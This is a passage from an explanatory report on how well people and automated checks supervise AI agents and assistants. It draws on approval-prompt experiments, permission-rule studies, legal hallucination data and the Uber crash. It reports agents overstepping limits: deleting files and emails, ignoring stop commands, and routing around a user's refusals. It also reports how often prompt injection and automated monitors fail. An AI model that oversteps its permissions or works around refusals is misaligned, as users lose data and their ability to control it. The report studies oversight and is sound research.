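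The published counts show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and adding a person helped even less than one would expect from the 13.6%.

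About 17% of testers refused the planted dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused it after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may already have been faster or less careful. Fatigue also can't be the main reason so few testers refused, because about 83% approved the command even early in a session.

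Anthropic published these figures while justifying a change to its product, and it also says the new mode helps customers produce more. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so approving a bad command did them no harm. A developer working on her own company's database might well refuse more often. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and these testers still missed most of the bad commands. I would treat 13.6% as good evidence that routine approval can fail badly, though it is a poor estimate of how often it fails at work.

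The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, without which a check that blocked every command would look perfect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports one for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. But that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Real overreach may also be harder to spot than the planted commands, because the agent is usually trying to help and the action looks like part of the job.

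Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions.

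In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison comments independently on these results. He accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it. In a test Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, all 720 such attacks failed against three Claude models with automated review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these extra safeguards, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about the review.

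### Does experience make people better supervisors?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does before handing back to the user), compared with 5% for new users.

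Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve every step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users focus their attention on the moments that need it.

The interruption rate could have risen, however, without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that all sessions contain the same number of turns. Raising the share of sessions without approval from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if people behaved the same way as before in each kind of session. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they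 may differ from new users in ways that experience doesn't explain.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may likewise come from users learning how to configure the product. Manual approval was the default, according to the text of the study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

The other possibility is growing complacency, and the surveys offer some support for it. Wu and colleagues found that greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type they tested. It had no significant association with the use of safeguards. If developers who gave agents more freedom were directing their attention better, they might instead have looked harder at the requests that still reached them or added other safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they stepped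 back after an agent had performed reliably several times, which is reasonable only if the earlier tasks resembled the new one.

Both readings could be right about different errors. According to The Decoder, people most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues most often intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may have learned to steer an agent towards the right result while paying less attention to the occasional command that could do serious damage. Dangerous commands may also just be rarer than misunderstandings. Counts of interruptions can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out the errors that nobody interrupted.

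Watching agents will also become harder if they work for longer at a stretch. Half of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Bainbridge wrote that people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour when little is happening, and few people will watch an agent for even that long.

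### Rules that say "ask"

People who don't want to answer prompts all day could write their own rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet that nobody had mentioned.

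One group approved or refused every action. The second group decided on only ten, because an AI model had already allowed the other eight, which were routine. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
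|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Time spent on permissions** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It also blocked about 15 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because people had to set them up first.

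The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking anything the user needed, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so their choice was understandable.

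It is less clear why people with standing rules approved 67% of overreach actions when asked, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Cautious people may have chosen "never", so they weren't asked and weren't counted in the 67%, but this can't explain the whole gap. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules approved the lounge pass when asked. Even if all the others would have refused it, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment can't test this, and participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

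Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted what participants had said before the simulation, when they were asked about some of the same cases. Under "ask" rules, the assistant later requested permission for 56 overreach actions that participants had said it should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or may have cared little because no real money or data was involved. Yan also assigned the last participants only to the group with standing rules, though the result was similar among those who joined before then.

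Yan suggests that software could help people write narrower rules, for example by noticing that a user always approves messages to one recipient and offering to allow them automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only show that someone was tired or had a deadline. Yan proposes asking the user to confirm the new rule, which reduces this risk unless the user approves that prompt out of habit too.

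A firm rule doesn't always capture what the user wants, either. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It overreached by changing others as well, though its permissions allowed this. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and took a different route. He couldn't tell whether that route respected his refusals. The employee may have the same problem if she stops her agent from cancelling a contract by email and it then uses the supplier's website.

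### Should automated review replace routine approval?

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The review lets routine actions through and aims to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent usually tries to find a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user must again approve actions manually.

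The best argument for the change to automated review is that people were rarely reviewing carefully. They approve nearly everything, switch the prompts off or write rules that make them pointless, and in the tester experiment they added almost nothing to what the automated check caught. The check's block rate in that experiment also stayed level however long the session lasted. An agent under automated review would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands as one under the testers' approval for the same number to get through. If the check missed 17% of dangerous commands, as the earlier version did with real overreach, the agent would still have to attempt about five times as many.

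Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping people involved in decisions. A user's request is rarely precise enough to show what she would accept, and some of the missing information exists only in her head, so even a better model couldn't infer it from the request. If an employee tells her agent to "sort out the suppliers we don't need", the agent can't tell from this that she has promised one of them another year. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it.

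The automated check's errors support this argument. Anthropic examined the actions its check had missed and found that the check had usually identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said earlier as permission. Yan also cites an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

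Wang and colleagues also cited industry practice as evidence, noting that none of the 21 systems they examined in April relied on a model to infer what the user wanted. Anthropic's decision four months later weakens that argument, although Claude Code still lets users set their own limits.

Their argument shows that users have to supply what they know at some point, but approving each action may be a poor way to do it. The employee can mention her promise when she reviews a plan, or set a rule that protects that supplier. If she is on her fortieth prompt of the morning, she may approve the cancellation without noticing the supplier's name. Wang and colleagues themselves describe current approval prompts as badly flawed, and propose combining automated screening with human judgement on selected actions.

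The checking rule gives an idea of which actions to select for human review. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost £5,000, so the expected loss is £5 per command. A check that misses 11% of dangerous commands reduces this to 55 pence. A person who catches 5% of the remaining dangerous commands, as the testers did, prevents about 3 pence of loss per prompt, but a five-second glance costs about 4 pence at £30 an hour. A careful reviewer who takes a minute and catches 70% prevents about 39 pence of loss but costs 50 pence, so neither review is worth it. If the command could destroy a database worth £500,000, however, the careful reviewer would prevent about £39 of loss for the same 50 pence.

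This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic also conceded in the earlier article that automated review is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. Some users already reserve their own review for high-stakes work. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses automated review for all his coding, but goes back to approving each action when the agent's work will reach other teams. His colleagues ban the most dangerous commands in their settings.

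Such a division relies on people using the attention they save on the requests that remain. Yan's experiment is a small test of this. Seven of the ten prompts in the group with automated review concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that had to review every request. People who saw fewer and more important prompts blocked no more of the overreach (53.9%, against 59.6%). Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so sparing a programmer hundreds of them could still help. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts.

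## How do misjudged outputs become accidents and harm?

The testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands did no damage, because the commands never ran. A user at work can also accept a wrong output without causing harm, either because she never acts on it or because she discovers the mistake while she can still reverse it.

An accident happens only when the system makes an error, the user misses it, someone acts on it, and nobody can undo the action in time. If the employee discovers the real 90-day notice period 100 days before the contract renews, she can still cancel it, but if she discovers it 80 days before, the company has to pay for another year.

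Undoing mistaken actions in time can matter as much as preventing the system's errors. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and its users miss 20. If people act on half of those 20 and undo 60% of the actions in time, four errors end in accidents. If they undid 90% in time, only one would. Cutting the system's errors from 100 to 25 would also leave one accident, but only if users stayed equally watchful.

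### Why a better system may not prevent many accidents

Users may well become less watchful as a system improves. Suppose a company's staff use an assistant for 10,000 outputs a year, of which 100 are wrong, and they miss 20 of those errors. The developer then releases a version that makes only 20 errors in 10,000 outputs. The staff come to trust it and miss about 17 of them.

| | Original system | Better system, same vigilance | Better system, less vigilance |
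|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs** | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| **Share that users catch** | 80% | 80% | 14% |
| **Errors that pass** | 20 | 4 | About 17 |

The number of errors that get past users is the number of outputs times the error rate times the share of errors that users miss. In an invented example, a new system makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, but users miss 86% of them instead of 20%, so the number that get past users falls by only 14%. Such a steep fall in vigilance would be extreme.

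Users can't become less vigilant than checking nothing. Staff who used to miss 20% of errors can at worst miss all of them, which is five times the share. If the number of outputs stays the same, a system that makes less than a fifth as many errors will therefore result in fewer missed errors, even if nobody checks anything. If staff used to miss only 5% of errors, the system would have to make less than a twentieth as many to guarantee this. Greater use can also cancel out an improvement. If the staff in the third column used the better system for 12,000 outputs instead of 10,000, they would miss about 21 errors, more than with the original system.

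Checking less can be a sensible response to a better system. Suppose each check costs £1 and each error that passes costs £500. With the original system, checking all 10,000 outputs costs £10,000 and prevents £40,000 of losses. With the better system, the same checks would still cost £10,000 but prevent only £8,000 of losses, so it makes financial sense to stop. All 20 of the better system's errors then pass, the same number that got past the checks on the original system, and the company saves £10,000. But if the errors harm customers, the company keeps the savings while the customers are no safer.

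When an AI system makes fewer errors, accidents fall in proportion if people still catch the same share of errors, they use the system just as often, and the remaining errors are no more harmful and no harder to reverse than before. The first condition is easiest to meet with a check that doesn't depend on how much the user trusts the system, such as software that automatically looks up every reference.

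### Invented cases in court filings

Court filings offer a partial test of whether better AI systems lead to fewer accidents. Generative AI sometimes invents court decisions, an error known as a hallucination, and people cite these decisions without looking them up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which courts have dealt with such material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools.

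Lawyers don't seem to be using AI less. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Summer associates are a small group, and most people in the database represented themselves, but the figures suggest that better tools have outweighed any loss of vigilance. Opposing lawyers and judges have reason to look up citations whatever tool produced them, so the fall probably means that fewer invented cases are reaching the courts. Some of the fall may disappear later, because Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, says the database will grow as new examples emerge.

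Other errors could be rising at the same time. Hicks says AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and checking citations won't reveal the second kind. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reports a warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond invented material. A lawyer who has stopped finding fake cases may therefore read the arguments less carefully.

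The database doesn't measure how often people catch invented cases, because a lawyer who deletes one before filing leaves no record. If courts noticed every invented case that was filed, and users had caught the fake citations in half of the affected filings beforehand, the 376 court cases recorded in the third quarter would mean that AI had produced fake citations for 752 filings. If users had caught 99%, the total would be 37,600. The same count could therefore reflect careless users or very careful ones. Courts also miss some invented cases, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were never challenged. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is also harder to interpret because its 100 cases include suspected as well as confirmed ones.

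Sometimes the court itself makes the mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a dispute over a Mississippi law that restricts teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. A US district court issued a temporary order against the law after a clerk used a generative AI tool. The order cited a decision that didn't exist, quoted invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court's staff could have compared the draft with the case file and the statute. The court later acknowledged that the draft should never have been filed, but called the errors clerical. In October 2026, a federal appeals court disagreed, threw out the preliminary injunction in the case and assigned the case to a different judge, but it could act only after the flawed order had been issued.

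### Errors that many users share

When many people use the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same standard contract, and each has a 2% chance of getting the notice period wrong. If their errors are independent, about 20 companies will have the wrong deadline. But if they all ask the same assistant, there may be a 2% chance that it misreads the clause for all 1,000. Both cases average 20 wrong deadlines, but lawyers can deal with 20 disputes more easily than 1,000 at once. The users may also all miss the error, because a misreading that sounds plausible to one will probably sound plausible to the rest.

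Second opinions are less useful for the same reason. If two assistants are each wrong on 2% of contracts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one contract in 2,500. If both run on the same model and make the same errors, both will be wrong on one in 50, and the employee will learn nothing from their agreement.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, put themselves in this position. They used ChatGPT because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and they filed a document citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. The case names and quotations looked realistic, but the lawyers could have looked for the decisions in another source. When the opposing lawyers and the court challenged them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated, according to Charlotin.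 The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, partly for misleading the court after the problem had come to light.

It is harder to establish how often one model's error misleads many users at once. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Topaz that found invented references in biomedical research, and reports that experts are no less likely to be fooled than others. This suggests that many people miss the same kind of error, but they may have used different models and received different invented references. One advantage of shared errors is that the developer can correct them for everybody once a single user reports them.

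### Errors that nobody notices

Unnoticed errors make a system look more reliable than it is. In the example with 10,000 outputs, staff using the original system found 80 errors, so its error rate appeared to be 0.8% when it was really 1%. Staff using the better system were less vigilant and found about three, so its error rate appeared to be 0.03% when it was really 0.2%. The better system was five times as reliable as the original, but it appeared almost 30 times as reliable to its users.

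If the staff use the lower figure to decide how much to check, they will check less, find fewer errors and think even better of the system. They may not learn the true rate until an error does damage that they can trace to its source. This feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence covers only parts of it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback did not learn to distrust an assistant that had been wrong every time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a paper about service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

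There is less evidence that greater reliability itself makes users of today's AI systems check less. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that it does, because people who keep getting good answers learn to be careless. But the essay has no data of its own and credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM as co-authors. Charlotin's quarterly figures suggest that even if Stein is right, the drop in checking need not cancel out the improvement in reliability.

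### When everyone counts on the person checking

A person who is supposed to catch errors can make a system more dangerous if others remove their own safeguards because they rely on her. Suppose an automatic warning catches 70 of every 100 hazards, and a manager believes that the person watching catches 80% of the hazards that reach her. He would expect six hazards to get through with the warning and 20 without it. If she actually catches only 14%, about 26 get through with the warning and 86 without it. Removing the warning would then let through about 60 more hazards, rather than the 14 he expects.

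Something similar happened before a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was a Volvo in which Uber had installed its own driving system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation of the crash.

The car was driving itself at 45 mph at night when Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across the road. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator in the driver's seat could have braked or steered at any time, but she was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid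 the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made the car depend heavily on the operator's attention. By design, its system would not brake hard to lessen the force of a crash, and relied on her to intervene. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, which the NTSB said had removed a layer of safety. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the safety operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

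The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. It ruled out fatigue and inexperience, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber restored the Volvo's safety features after the crash, which shows that doing so was possible. But one crash cannot show how often operators had braked in time on earlier trips, so we can't judge from it how well people supervised these cars in general.

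### Agents and damage that users cannot undo

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for approval. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet done damage. Agents had overwritten source code, erased entire drives and leaked passwords.

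Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt didn't give enough information for an informed decision (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the user won't know unless she opens it and reads it. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and flaws in the software that carries out its commands contributed to 218, so more careful users would have prevented only some of the damage.

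Many users noticed the problem too late to fix it because the agent had already acted. Among the reports that contained this information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but in 40% of cases at least some of it was permanent, and in another 29% recovery took substantial effort. The figures for noticing and recovery come from different subsets of the reports, so we can't combine them.

These percentages reflect what people report, which may not be typical. Someone whose drive has been erased is likely to post about it, but someone who refuses a dangerous command or quickly restores a file probably won't, so the true share of permanent damage may be lower than 40%. Other harms, such as leaked passwords, may be underreported because victims never notice them. In 8% of the reports, the affected user remained unaware of the harm. The reports also can't be used to measure how often permission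 prompts work, because they omit nearly all the cases in which a user said no.

In one well-known case, the user noticed the damage while it was happening. Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly (2026), it performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox, where it deleted more than 200 emails. She saw this on her phone and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

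Once the deletions began, Yue judged the situation well and acted quickly, but the control on her phone didn't work. Her earlier decision to trust the agent with her real inbox was weaker, because a small test inbox may not reveal problems that appear only in a large one. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she thinks the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session so the model can keep working. Compaction can remove a user's instructions, which Zhong and colleagues found in 28 of their reports. If Yue is right, testing the agent for longer on the small inbox might never have exposed the problem.

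Her explanation remains unconfirmed. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but might have missed something and hadn't yet worked out what.

### Correct warnings that people ignore

People can also cause harm by rejecting a correct output. Frequent false alarms can lead users to ignore the correct warnings too, as with the contract tool whose flags were mostly false. If a tool gives the employee 100 warnings about her agent each month and only two concern actions that would do real damage, she may come to dismiss them all. A tool with only ten warnings, including the same two, might protect her better because she would be more likely to keep reading them.

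Users sometimes go further and switch a safeguard off. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that run in a restricted environment, where the restrictions can block legitimate work. When a command is blocked, the agent asks to run it again without the restriction, and after many such requests, some users turn the restriction off entirely. In another report, a user disabled protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

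Uber's engineers may have faced a similar problem. The article *Blind Spot* reports that they had disabled the test car's emergency steering and braking because these were known to behave erratically. Unnecessary hard braking can itself cause a crash, so they had some reason to do this, but it left the car more dependent on the operator. In these cases, people disabled a safeguard before the accident rather than dismissing a correct warning when it appeared, so the cases are only indirect evidence of what repeated false alarms do.

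Accidents caused by ignoring a correct output are also easy to miss in the records. Charlotin's database covers cases in which someone relied on invented material, so it would not include a lawyer who ignored an AI system's correct warning that a case was fake. That mistake would probably look like ordinary human error. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians more often stuck with a wrong answer despite the system's correct advice than abandoned a right answer because of its wrong advice. A hospital that recorded only the errors its AI system introduced would miss the larger group of errors.

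## Which aids help users tell good outputs from bad ones?

Aids such as explanations, confidence scores and forced pauses are meant to help users catch an AI system's errors. But an aid can reduce overreliance without helping users tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose an assistant gets ten of 100 contract summaries wrong and its users accept them all. The developer adds a warning that AI makes mistakes, and users then reject one summary in five at random. On average, they now reject two of the wrong summaries, so overreliance (the share of wrong summaries they accept) falls from 100% to 80%, but they also reject 18 right ones. A better aid would lead users to reject a larger share of the wrong summaries than of the right ones.

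Researchers often measure discrimination by asking people to rate how likely each answer is to be right. They then work out how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives a score of 50% and perfect judgement gives 100%.

### Explanations

An explanation should give users something to test, but in early experiments people often took it as a reason to agree. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) summarise two of these experiments in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In the one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations could make people agree with the AI more but did not lead to better decisions than confidence scores alone. In the other, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice.

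Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easier, and Microsoft (2024) drew a similar lesson in its review of the research. Suppose the assistant quotes the renewal clause and gives its page number, so that checking costs the employee £2 instead of £20. With a 2% error rate and a 70% chance that a check catches an error, she should now check whenever a wrong notice period would cost more than about £143, rather than about £1,430. If the assistant explains only that annual contracts usually have 30 days' notice, she saves nothing, because she still has to find the clause.

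The explanations that language models usually write don't help much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 people read three older models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, along with explanations. People averaged 59–60% on a measure of how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, scored 75–78%. In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

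Explanations that cite specific evidence may help users more. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 24 trivia matches in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited particular clues from the question. In one case, an AI system agreed with the players and reported 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the question's wording.

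Gor and colleagues also found that players favoured explanations that contained quotes or used words similar to the question's, though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Citing specific evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for predicting both the players' choice and a right answer.

However, the tournament did not vary the explanations at random, so the better AI systems may have cited more evidence and also been right more often for other reasons. In that case, training every system to cite evidence could make wrong answers more convincing without making them less common. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for product teams, warns that people can trust an output more just because it includes sources. A page number helps the employee only if she checks the page, and it won't reveal a penalty clause that the summary leaves out.

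### Confidence scores and hedged wording

If a model's internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than its users can, an obvious remedy is to give users that information. Steyvers and colleagues produced versions of the explanations in which the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal probabilities by keeping only the ratings of explanations where the wording matched those probabilities. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

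They still didn't answer the multiple-choice questions any better. To improve on a doubtful answer, a person has to find a better one, and most participants didn't know enough to do that. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues had a similar result. Their participants were more likely to accept advice with a high confidence score than with a low one, but made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI system. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, as the employee can by opening the contract.

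Hedging also has to appear in the right places. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a discrimination score of only 56%. Some questions left out what they referred to, so models had to guess, but only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted to these questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

If the contract assistant is wrong 2% of the time and hedges at these rates, a hedged answer has a 4.3% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one 1.7%. When an error would cost £5,000, checking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above about 0.6%, so the employee should check both kinds of answer. When an error would cost £1,000, that threshold rises to about 2.9%, so she should check only the hedged answers. She would then check 11% of the answers but leave three quarters of the wrong ones unchecked.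 These hedging rates come from models that were wrong on more than 40% of the questions they attempted, and an assistant that makes fewer errors might hedge differently.

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much hedges could help if they were better placed. In recordings of a puzzle game, a person described a piece, and an AI system chose one of 24 and placed it. The 210 participants saw the exchange and said whether the AI system had picked the right piece. In most versions, they couldn't see the board. The system's original messages were often vague or just repeated the person's description. Judging from these messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their discrimination score was 50%, no better than guessing.

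Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about selected wrong placements. This group accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones, a large improvement in telling them apart. But the researchers knew which placements were wrong and put the hedges there. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions.

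Precise descriptions also helped, though less than the well-placed hedges, and they don't depend on the system detecting its own mistake. An employee whose agent reports that it has "sent the notice" has nothing to check, but if the report names the supplier and the contract's end date, she may notice that the agent has cancelled the wrong contract.

Numeric confidence scores can also mislead users who compare systems, because a wrong answer can have a higher score than a right one. One question in the tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When players relied on confidence scores to revise their answers, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

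### Telling users about a system's limits

Developers can also describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI, tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each rated an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. One group received basic instructions without examples, while three others also saw examples of confident predictions, doubtful predictions or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

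The examples made little difference. Disclosing the limitations had no reliable effect on people's trust in the system as a whole and only a small effect on their trust in individual predictions. The briefings explained about 3% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's actual performance, while the set of cases they saw explained about 31%.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered more than the briefing. But some of the 31% may come from how the gap between trust and accuracy is calculated. The AI system's accuracy differed between the sets of cases, so the gap would differ even if everyone reported 70% trust. In the raw trust ratings, the cases explained only slightly more of the variation (6.4%) than the briefings did (a further 5.4%).

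People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They did not know the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The study measured trust rather than reliance, so it can't show whether a briefing would lead anyone to reject a wrong prediction.

### Pauses and answering first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they accept advice. One example is asking users for their own answer before they see the system's. According to Ventura and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that this reduces overreliance and can improve joint performance, even when explanations are available.

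If the employee had to answer before seeing the summary, she would have to read the contract first, so she would save no time. A short pause would take less time, but she may just wait for the button to work.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether aids work better when they adapt to the user's current trust in the system. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI system's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

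The doctors' mistakes were closely related to how much they trusted the system. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it contradicted them and was right, they kept their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

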